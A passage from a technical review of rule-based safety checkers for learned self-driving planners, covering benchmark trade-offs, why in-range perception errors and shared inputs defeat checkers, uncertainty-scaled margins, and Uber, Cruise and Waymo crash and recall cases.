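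Some of the gain is specific to nuPlan. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* also tested the planners on 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle that drives in bike lanes. In that test, the rules lowered PLUTO's score from 87.77 to 83.49 and worsened its collision score. The researchers attribute the drop to designs tailored to nuPlan. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the benchmark's simple simulated drivers with more realistic learned ones, and both the rule-based planners and the hybrid planner scored lower. Developers therefore can't assume that a fallback layer's benefit will carry over to a new vehicle or city.

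### Whether the gain shrinks as planners improve

The rules added fewer points to stronger planners, partly because these had less room to improve. The weak GameFormer gained 66.6 points, while PLUTO and the Diffusion Planner gained only about 4. The Diffusion Planner recovered a slightly larger share of its missing points than PLUTO did. *CoPlanner* (2025) likewise found that light post-processing still improved a planner that already beat most purely learned ones.

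*AutoAgent0* shows a steeper decline in benefit as the planner improves. In its full system, a vision-language model also plans ways out after a rejection. This system raised the share of successful routes from 32.0% to 69.0% for the weakest planner, from 63.4% to 83.4% for a better one, and from 85.0% to 90.3% for the best, BridgeDrive. The comparison may understate the benefit for BridgeDrive, because the checker used BridgeDrive's own detector and so added less new information.

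The averages also don't show that the layer helps mainly with unfamiliar hazards. Each Fail2Drive route comes in two versions, one with familiar objects and one with the same hazard in an unfamiliar form. Adding the layer barely changed BridgeDrive's success rate on familiar routes (95.0% to 95.3%) but raised it from 75.0% to 85.3% on unfamiliar ones. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found a similar pattern with their clipping guard and a different planner. Success fell slightly on familiar routes, from 93.3% to 92.3%, and rose from 70.7% to 81.3% on unfamiliar ones. As planners improve, the layer contributes less to ordinary driving but remains useful in situations outside the training data, so it will look increasingly unnecessary on benchmarks of mostly ordinary driving.

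### The price in slow driving

A layer that mostly brakes can reduce collisions but leave the car stuck. In *AutoAgent0*, the rule-based check used alone cut collisions by 79% but lowered the share of successful routes from 63.4% to 60.0%. In a separate comparison, braking whenever the car violated an RSS distance lowered success from 63.8% to 55.6%. The full system raised success to 83.4% by finding ways around obstacles, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route because the car was moving again.

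Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report a similar trade-off on unfamiliar routes. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and vehicle collisions from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more routes ran out of time. In one case, the planner steered into the oncoming lane and the guard, which can block a bad command but can't plan a way back, stopped the car there.

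*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes software that adjusts a learned planner's trajectories and normally rewards progress along the route. On 36 test routes, the car completed 22 and had 10 collisions. Without the reward for progress, it had only 2 collisions but completed just 15 routes. Developers who counted only collisions would prefer the second version and, in the extreme case, a car that never moves. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore argues that developers should always report both the collision rate and how often the fallback runs.

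A checker can intervene often without making trips more successful. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a simulated car with faulty commands, such as ones that skipped a required stop. One collision checker intervened about 50 times per run, yet 40% of trips succeeded, compared with 44% without any checker, a difference within the margin of error. The checker checked for collisions, and most of these faults did not cause any.

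### The case against fixed fallbacks

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, make the critics' case most directly. They argue that fallback layers take a lot of expert work to design, do not improve with data and hold back the learned planner. To test this, they added a fallback to Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores 8,192 possible trajectories and picks the best. They used this measure, with each part between 0 and 1:

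$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on road} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{comfort} + 5\,\text{progress}}{12}$$

Here TTC is the time-to-collision score. The results, multiplied by 100, were:

| | Planner alone | With fallback | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 90.3 | 63.1–65.9 | 92.6 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2–13.2 | 85.9 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.1–99.7 | 99.5 |
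| Time to collision | 93.9 | 96.7–99.1 | 98.0 |

The fallback improved safety, but the car hardly moved. By this formula, a car that made no progress but was otherwise perfect would score 58. Centaur achieved almost the same safety without the loss of progress. It sorts 100 candidate trajectories into five directions and measures how evenly the network's scores are spread among them. An even spread suggests uncertainty, so Centaur slightly adjusts the network's weights while the car is driving so that the scores favour one direction more clearly.

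These numbers are strong evidence against the fallback that Sima and colleagues tested, but not against rule-based layers in general. Their fallback ran when the network was uncertain, whether or not its trajectory broke a rule. It then used the nearest of 20 fixed trajectories without checking it against the scene. SafetyNet generates its alternatives for the current lane and checks each one, and its passive driving rose by 29.5%, a much smaller drawback. Sima and colleagues also scored each 4-second plan separately, whereas a car on the road could return to the learned planner as soon as a new plan passed.

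The trigger was inaccurate. At the published threshold, the best version detected 62.8% of the planner's failures and classified 73.6% of all cases correctly. Failures made up 15.6% of cases, so in 1,000 cases it would catch 98 of 156 failures and raise about 206 false alarms. If the roughly 300 flagged plans were all replaced with ones that made no progress, average progress would still be above 55. The reported average was 8.2, which suggests that the fallback ran far more often in the main comparison.

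Centaur has a related weakness, because it also relies on the network's uncertainty. Sima and colleagues show a case in which the network was confidently wrong and the adjustment did not change its choice. A rule against leaving the road could reject that trajectory regardless of the network's confidence.

The criticism that fixed rules cannot learn is harder to answer. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, offer a compromise that gives the rules more weight in unfamiliar scenes. A rule-based planner assigns each candidate trajectory a number of imaginary examples, $\beta$, and the network adds its own estimate $n$ of how much support the training data provide:

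$$\beta_{\text{final}} = \beta_{\text{rules}} + n$$

Suppose the rules contribute 80 examples for braking and 20 for continuing. In a familiar scene, the network might add 100 for braking and 900 for continuing, so continuing gets 84% of the total. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add only 1 and 9, so continuing gets 26% and the car brakes. In tests on nuPlan data, combining the rules and the network this way improved safety metrics in unfamiliar driving by an average of 38.43% over the learned planner alone.

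The compromise removes the firm limit that makes a boundary check useful. In the familiar scene, the rules came out four to one for braking, but the system still followed the network. That helps if the rules are too cautious, but it is dangerous if the scene only looks familiar because the perception system has missed something.

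## Why a believable wrong value passes

A boundary check tests only whether a value lies in the accepted range, so it misses every wrong value inside that range, such as a believable but false speed. Even a correctly coded check would accept such a value, because the rule is to accept anything in the range.

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) illustrates the problem with a program that calculates the sine of $x$ to within 5%. A checker rejects any result above 1, because no sine is larger than that. For $x = 0.5$ the right answer is about 0.48, so the checker rejects 1.1 but accepts 0.9. A second rule, that the result cannot be much larger than $x$, rejects 0.9 but still accepts 0.3.

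Popov and Strigini call this a partial checker because its specification has gaps, unlike that of a complete checker. For some functions, engineers can build a complete checker that works out the input from the output and compares it with the original input. For perception, the checker would have to reconstruct the camera and lidar data from the object list, but the list omits nearly everything in that data. The radar method described earlier takes a similar approach for a single quantity, a vehicle's heading.

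### Two scenes with the same object list

The argument also applies to more sophisticated checkers if they read only the object list. Suppose that in scene A the vehicle ahead is doing 20 m/s and the list gives 20. In scene B it is doing 10 m/s, a larger error than in the running example, but the list is identical. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two lists and $c$ is the checker's decision about a given trajectory, then

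$$L_A = L_B \ \Rightarrow\ c(L_A) = c(L_B)$$

If a trajectory is safe in A but not in B, a checker that receives the same input in both scenes must either miss the danger in B or raise a false alarm in A. Neither a different threshold nor a more sophisticated program can avoid both errors with that input. To tell the scenes apart, the checker needs information that differs between them, such as earlier lists or a sensor reading.

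Narrowing the accepted range reduces misses but causes more false alarms. On a motorway, a rule that accepted only speeds between 15 and 45 m/s would catch some false readings, but it would also reject every correct report of a stationary queue, just when the car most needs the list. This dilemma is why *Certified Control* says a monitor cannot be simple enough to verify, tolerant enough not to intervene needlessly, and sensitive enough to keep the car safe in a wide range of conditions, all at once. Being both tolerant and sensitive takes sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

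*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring this trade-off by how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much performance the system loses. Developers need the right answers to calculate any of these, so they can do it on labelled recordings but not while the car drives.

The share of errors that a checker catches also depends on the network it checks. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in a test, of which 90 are impossible values and 10 are believable. A rule that catches only the impossible values, but catches all of them, catches 90% of the errors. If retraining removes 85 of the impossible values and none of the believable ones, the same rule catches 5 of the remaining 15 errors, or 33%, although it still misses only 10. Networks learn from recordings of real traffic, so training may well remove impossible values first.

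Some in-range errors are harmless. If the vehicle ahead is doing 22 m/s and the list gives 20, the car keeps a longer gap than it needs. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test that compares the actions that are safe in the perceived scene with those that are safe in the true one. An error is a potential risk if it makes an unsafe action appear safe.

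### A wrong speed in the RSS formula

With the RSS parameters used earlier, a car doing 20 m/s may need 65.4 m to stop, including its response time. The formula subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead, which depends on that vehicle's speed $v_f$:

$$d_{\min} = 65.4 - \frac{v_f^2}{2 \times 8}$$

If the vehicle ahead is doing 10 m/s but the list gives 20, the results are:

| | Speed of the vehicle ahead | Its stopping distance | Smallest safe gap |
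|---|---|---|---|
| According to the object list | 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| In reality | 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 59.1 m |

The checker approves a plan to hold 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, which is 14 m too short. If the vehicle ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 6.3 m. Even if perception corrects its error as soon as that braking begins, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² after its 0.5 s response time, the car hits the stationary vehicle at about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

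*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that an RSS rule reduces future safety to a condition the car can check using current values. This makes the rule practical, but one wrong value can invalidate the conclusion about the next several seconds.

If the list gives the positions correctly, the checker eventually intervenes. The gap shrinks by 10 m every second, and the checker rejects the plan once the gap falls below 40.4 m. With the right speed, it would have rejected the plan at 59.1 m, so the error delays braking by about 1.9 s. If the list also shows a constant gap, the checker never intervenes.

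Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect reasonable measurement errors to cause few dangerous mistakes, because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps much more than the minimum gap. In this example, an extra 10 m would be enough if the speed were overestimated by up to about 4.5 m/s, but not by 10 m/s. If the planner also calculates its comfortable gap from the list, the same error shortens that gap too.

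They acknowledge that even a small position error can matter. In their example, a car travels at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m away. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and the car cannot change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is at the roadside, the car doesn't need to brake hard. The two positions are only 5 m apart, about 3% of the distance to the vehicle.

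### An error that grows slowly

Tightening a limit on change does not catch every gradual error. Suppose a rule allows the reported speed to change by up to 1 m/s between lists 0.1 s apart. The vehicle ahead stays at 10 m/s, but its reported speed rises by 0.5 m/s with each list. After 2 s, the reported speed is 20 m/s, and the rule has accepted all 20 changes.

A limit of 0.4 m/s per list would catch this drift immediately, but it would also reject correct reports of any vehicle braking harder than 4 m/s². In an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the speed changes by 0.8 m/s per list, so the limit for braking must be at least that high. Engineers could set a tighter limit for speeding up, since ordinary cars accelerate less sharply than they brake. But a drift of 0.3 m/s per list would pass even a limit of 0.4 m/s, and the error would reach 10 m/s after 3.3 s.

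A limit on how much a reported value can change cannot catch a value that wrongly stays the same. If the vehicle ahead slows from 20 to 10 m/s while its reported speed stays at 20, the reported change is zero, which is within any such limit.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, measured how large such errors must be before simple rules catch them. They added errors to the true object list from the CARLA simulator and passed the result to a monitor with two parts. One part checks whether each object moves plausibly, by testing whether its acceleration stays within 7 m/s² and whether it is where its reported speed should have taken it. The other part compares object positions with lidar points.

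| Error added | Size above which the monitor caught it reliably | Size that is typically dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Brief speed error | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Constant speed error | 6 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Constant position error | 0.7 m | 1 m |

The monitor is good at catching brief speed errors because they imply impossible accelerations. A constant error implies no acceleration, so only the position test can catch it, and that test must allow for measurement noise. A constant error between 3 and 6 m/s can therefore be dangerous and still pass. In the RSS example, overestimating the speed of the vehicle ahead by 6 m/s would shorten the required gap by about 13 m.

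The drift of 0.5 m/s per list equals an acceleration of 5 m/s², so it is also within the monitor's limit. The position test might catch it once the error reached about 6 m/s, after 1.2 s. The lidar part cannot detect speed errors because it uses only positions. But it is the only part that can catch a constant position error, since an object that is always 1 m out of place still moves consistently.

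### A wrong label and a missing object

A wrong class can make a collision check pass even when every measurement is right. Suppose a pedestrian is 3 m from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The car is 20 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, so both will reach the same point in 2 s. If the network labels the person as a pedestrian, the prediction software predicts that they will walk into the car's path, and the checker rejects the plan. If the network labels the person as a post, the software predicts no movement, so the checker finds 3 m of clearance and accepts the plan.

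A rule that fixed objects must not move could catch the mistake, provided the tracker still reports 1.5 m/s. It would not help with a pedestrian standing at the kerb, about to cross, because a speed of zero is normal for both pedestrians and posts. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a standing pedestrian a reserve of 50 cm, based on a 0.5 s delay followed by braking. A post needs no such reserve, so a path 40 cm from the pedestrian would fail the check if the label were correct but could pass if the pedestrian were labelled as a post.

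If perception misses the pedestrian altogether, the rules have nothing to test. Many of them have the form "for every object in the list, condition $\varphi$ holds". In logic, such a statement is true of an empty list $O$:

$$O = \varnothing \ \Rightarrow\ \forall i \in O:\ \varphi(i)$$

An empty list therefore passes all these rules, however strict $\varphi$ is.

### When the planner and the checker share the list

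A checker that reads the same wrong speed as the planner is especially likely to fail when the planner does.

This matters because developers may be tempted to multiply the two failure rates. Suppose that, in a million situations where the car needs to brake, the planner fails to brake in 1,000. In a separate test on a million unsafe plans, the checker accepts 1,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be $0.001 \times 0.001$, or one in a million. But suppose that half of each component's failures come from the same errors in the object list:

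| Cause | Planner fails | Checker fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object list | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| The component's own mistakes | 500 | 500 | About 0.25 |
| Total per million | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 500 |

The learned system and the checker both fail in about 500 situations instead of one. Proving the checker's code correct could remove its own mistakes, but that would prevent less than one of these joint failures.

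For two components that each fail with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1 - p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the table it is about 0.5.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measures this correlation for networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters. It was close to 0.60 even when the networks had different designs, training data and starting weights. The figure may not apply to traffic, but a planner and a checker that read the same list have even more in common than these networks did. Training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

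In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) considers two sensor systems that each fail with a probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Weast explicitly assumes that they fail independently, and squares this figure to get a probability of $4 \times 10^{-10}$ that both fail, which is 50,000 times lower. The calculation is correct under that assumption, but it would be wrong for a planner and a checker that share a list.

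Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more careful because they include a factor $c$ for how much more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. For three systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, they show that the chance of a miss is at most $3cp^2$. If $p$ is $10^{-5}$ and $c$ is 1, the limit is $3 \times 10^{-10}$, which meets their target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. With $c = 500$, as in the table, the limit rises to $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. They argue that $c$ should be small for different kinds of sensor, but that argument does not apply to a shared list.

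In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) include this dependence in a model of accidents. They assume, without measuring it, that the driving policy, including any safety monitors, fails with a probability of 0.001 once perception has failed, compared with $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ otherwise. For a checker whose only input is the wrong list, the probability could be close to 1. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because one shared failure can disable several of them.

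### Assuming the worst

A checker can keep the same inputs but rely on them less. If an object's class keeps changing, Weast proposes assuming the worst reasonable case, so that the car can pass safely whatever the object is. Similarly, if the checker always assumes that the vehicle ahead might already be stationary, it requires the full 65.4 m gap, and overestimating that vehicle's speed cannot make the gap too short.

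This protection slows the car and takes up more road space even when the list is right. The car would always keep the longer gap, and it would slow down for every post near its path in case the post was a pedestrian. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) make the same point about parked cars in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Any parked car might hide a child about to run out, but treating every one as if it did would cause permanent gridlock.

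Koopman and colleagues examined what RSS requires when conditions are uncertain. For two vehicles at 25 m/s, they calculated minimum gaps from 1.4 to 727 m, depending on how hard each can brake. Using the largest gap on every road would be safe but impractical, so they propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving a safe gap for each. The car then has to determine which region it is in.

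This makes the rules much less restrictive, but choosing the wrong region is also an in-range error. Their table gives a gap of 40.5 m if the car can brake at 0.6 to 1.0 g and the vehicle ahead at 0.7 to 1.0 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s². On ice, where the car can brake at only 0.1 to 0.3 g, it needs 338 m. A car that mistakes the ice for dry asphalt will accept 40.5 m, because it is relying on a proof that is correct only for dry roads.

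They also doubt that better filtering can remove measurement errors completely. There is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash. The car has to react so quickly that it may not be feasible to collect enough readings to push that chance below one in a billion per hour.

### Margins scaled to uncertainty

A less costly approach is to add margin only when perception is unsure. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *PURSS*, extend RSS in this way. Perception reports a range of speeds instead of one speed, and a broader class, such as "obstruction", when it cannot tell a vehicle from a fixed object. An action counts as safe only if it would be safe in every state $s$ within the reported set $S$:

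$$\text{Safe}(S) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \text{Safe}(s)$$

In the speed example, the checker would use the lowest speed in the range. The vehicle ahead is actually travelling at 10 m/s, so the true minimum gap is 59.1 m.

| Speed reported by perception | Lowest speed in the range | Required gap | Decision on a 45 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ± 0.5 m/s | 19.5 m/s | 41.6 m | Accept |
| 20 ± 3 m/s | 17 m/s | 47.3 m | Reject |
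| 20 ± 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 59.1 m | Reject |

The method works well when the perception system's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If an object at the kerb could be a pedestrian or a post according to those estimates, the plan has to be safe for both, so the car slows down. The car can drive normally past posts identified with confidence, which makes the method much more practical than assuming the worst everywhere.

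But a network can report a wrong value with high confidence, as the perception tests described earlier showed. If it reports 20 ± 0.5 m/s when the true speed is 10 m/s, the range adds only 1.2 m to the gap. Salay and colleagues therefore require networks to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that ranges given with 99% confidence contain the true value 99% of the time.

Calibration holds on average, so it does not guarantee safety in any particular scene. Over 10,000 object lists, about 17 minutes of driving, a perfectly calibrated network may give 100 ranges that don't contain the true value. All 100 could occur in a single 10-second period when an unusual trailer is in front of the car. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 200 m in that time. Calibration on test data may also fail on roads that differ from those in the data.

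In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) let developers choose an acceptable risk that the true safety margin is larger than the one the car applies. In a simplified version with one speed, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the checker would subtract 3.1 m/s from the reported speed, and the required gap would rise from 40.4 to 47.5 m. If the standard deviation is really 3 m/s, subtracting 3.1 m/s leaves a risk of about 15%. Koopman and colleagues avoid putting probability distributions into RSS because this could undo much of the benefit of a provable rule.

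Another option is to correct the reported value. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect, then looks for corrections to the network's output that keep the whole system safe. For example, if true speeds from 15 to 22 m/s could all produce a reading of 20, a cautious correction would report 15. This would still be too high if the true speed was 10 m/s, so the correction depends on accurate information about the network's errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise notes that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee of safety.

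An object missing from the list has no speed range or class to widen, so PURSS can handle it only by treating "the lane is clear" as another claim that might be wrong. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* gives example requirements for these claims. The permitted chance of error is $10^{-4}$ for telling a vehicle from a fixed obstruction and $10^{-9}$ for deciding whether anything is in the lane. Perception has to meet the $10^{-9}$ level continuously. Czarnecki concedes that developers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance needs.

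## Crashes and recalls caused by believable errors

Since 2018, cars from Uber, Cruise and Waymo have crashed, or driven where they should not have, because of values that looked normal. Some of these values were false. Others were correct, but the software applied a bad rule to them or no rule covered the situation.

Companies rarely publish what a checker did in these cases, so it is usually hard to establish. A company that recalls driving software in the US files a form with NHTSA that has a field for the cause. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), on a crash in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, that field contains only "NR", for "not reported". The field is blank in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Both companies describe the defect elsewhere on the form, but neither lists the checks that were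 running or their results. Claims that a checker accepted a wrong value are therefore often inferred from what the car did.

### Uber in Tempe: the lost tracking history

The best-documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph) at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at about 17 m/s and she died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software interpreted her:

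| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
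| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected her from 107 m away, so perception did not miss her. The false value was her predicted path. Uber's software based this on an object's earlier positions and on a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. In simplified form, the predicted position across the road after a time $\tau$ is

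$$\hat{x}(\tau) = x_0 + \hat{v}\,\tau$$

where $x_0$ is the current position and $\hat{v}$ is the speed estimated from earlier ones. Without earlier positions there is no estimate of speed, and the software treated her as stationary.

The NTSB's positions and lane widths imply that the pedestrian was crossing at roughly 1.8 m/s. At 3.9 s before impact, she had just entered the 4.1 m wide lane next to the car's. In the remaining time she would walk about 7 m, across that lane and 3 m into the car's. Extending a straight line through her recorded positions would therefore have predicted the collision almost 4 s ahead. Instead, the software did not place her in the car's path until 4.1 s after first detecting her.

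The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only by tracking them continuously as pedestrians and measuring their movement.

Each line of the table is believable on its own, because vehicles sometimes stand still and bicycles often follow lanes. A collision check that used these predicted paths would have found nothing in the way until the last 1.5 s.

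The sequence as a whole is much less believable. A rule that objects must keep their class would have flagged it 5.2 s before impact, when the car was about 100 m away. Braking at a moderate 2.5 m/s² from then on would have stopped the car in 80 m. The NTSB mentions no such rule, and Uber's software reported no fault during the trip. However, a car that braked at every class change would brake very often, since the class assigned to the cyclist in the KITTI recording changed four times in 0.2 s.

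### Uber in Tempe: the braking rules

By 1.2 s before impact, the software had recognised that a collision was imminent. What happened next depended on fixed rules:

- An emergency was any situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³.
- In an emergency, the software held back its braking for 1 s, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over.
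- After that second, it braked up to the two limits only if this would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and doing 19.3 m/s. To stop in that distance, it needed to brake at

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This was above the limit, so the software waited one second. By then the collision was unavoidable, so the software never braked hard. The alert sounded 0.2 s before impact.

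The delay is the most shocking of these rules, but removing it alone would have changed little. The following figures ignore the time that brakes need to build up pressure:

| Response from 1.2 s before impact | Speed on reaching the pedestrian's position |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 17.4 m/s |
| Braking at once, within both limits | 15.6 m/s |
| Braking at 7 m/s² at once | 8.0 m/s |
| Braking at 9 m/s² at once | Stops after 21 m |

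Police measurements showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, it would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. The comfort-like limit on how quickly braking could change therefore hindered the car more than the second of waiting did.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might have made the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 11 m/s (25 mph), so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

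The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 4.5 m/s in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, staged the crash with a dummy on a closed course. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

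With both systems held back, the operator was the fallback. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about 1 s before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. Uber's braking rules, like comma.ai's argument that doing nothing is always safe, made sense only if someone was watching the road.

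### Cruise: the hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise said the car hit the bus at about 4.5 m/s (10 mph), according to The Robot Report.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how one of its cars hit an articulated bus. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down.

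The false value was again a prediction. The rear of the bus was in plain view, and the bus's actual movement contradicted the prediction. Suppose the car is 10 m behind the bus and both are moving at 8 m/s when the bus starts to brake at 2 m/s². If the software predicts that the bus will keep its speed, the predicted gap stays at 10 m and a collision check passes. The real gap shrinks to 6 m after 2 s and 1 m after 3 s.

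A check that used the measured movement of the rear section would do better. In this example, the time to collision falls to 2 s about 1.7 s after the bus begins to brake. If the car then responds within 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s², it can only just stop in time. Cruise did not report whether it ran such a check. There may have been none, or it may have used the same prediction as the planner.

Cruise also did not report how long the wrong prediction lasted. It said only that the error required the bus to slow down "within a few seconds" of its front disappearing from view. The flaw arrived with a software release on 12 January and stayed in the cars for 72 days, until an update on 25 March. Nothing had revealed it before the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise found no other collision from the same cause.

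### Cruise: a frontal impact classed as a side impact

The second Cruise case began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Cruise car braked hard and steered to the right, but still ran into her and stopped.

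The worst error came next. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had two main responses to a collision, staying in place or pulling over out of traffic. It chose between them based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classed this impact as lateral, so the car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath it.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car moved about 6 m at 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph). That would take about 2 s at constant speed, or longer if the car accelerated from a standstill, so the misclassification lasted at least about 2 s.

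Pulling over makes sense after a side scrape, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. The rule failed because its input, the software's classification of the impact, was wrong. The software also had the car's position wrong and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. With the right position, the car might have had no reason to move, even with the impact misjudged.

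Limits on the manoeuvre would not have helped, because the car moved slowly over a short distance towards the side of the road, as a cautious car should after a minor collision. A collision check needs an object to test, and the software was no longer tracking the pedestrian. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The Autopian's *internal report shows cruise didnt think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was* quotes a passage in which Exponent adds that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

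The car finally stopped because her body had interfered with a wheel, which triggered a fault in the wheel-speed readings. A simple check on the car's hardware, unrelated to pedestrians, ended the manoeuvre.

A more useful rule could have used what the car had detected a moment earlier. If a tracked pedestrian disappears directly in front of the car at the moment of an impact, the car should stay still because the person may be underneath it. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash, but did not publish the new rule.

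Cruise estimated that, because of this flaw, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collision, Cruise would have had to drive about three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles. The recall covered 950 units, with production dates going back two years.

There may be more detail about the software than has been published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel included Exponent's analysis in its report for Cruise, but Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, noted that the published version was heavily redacted.

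### Waymo: a towed pickup and a utility pole

Two Waymo recalls from 2024 concern objects that a car can locate correctly and still misjudge. In one, the software mispredicted the motion of a towed pickup. Prediction software normally predicts that a vehicle will travel roughly in the direction it is pointing, but a towed vehicle goes wherever the tow truck pulls it. If a pickup is towed at 15° to its direction of travel, a prediction based on its heading will be about 5 m too far to one side after 20 m. The pickup's measured size, speed and heading could all be correct and within the limits of a runtime check, even though the predicted path was off by more than the width of a lane.

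The other recall followed a collision with a utility pole that the software had given too low a damage score. Damage scores help keep a car from braking hard for a plastic bag. But a collision check that ignores objects below a certain score will accept a path through a pole with too low a score, even if the software has located the pole correctly. A limit on the score would not catch the error, because many objects normally have low scores. A rule that treated anything tall, narrow and stationary as solid might have caught it, though it would also cause some unnecessary stops.

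### Waymo: correct detections with the wrong response

In two later recalls, the main problem appears to have been the car's response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) concerns flooded lanes on faster roads, where a car could detect water that might be too deep to drive through, then slow down without stopping. Better perception would not correct this because the car had already detected the water, so the rule needed to require a stop.

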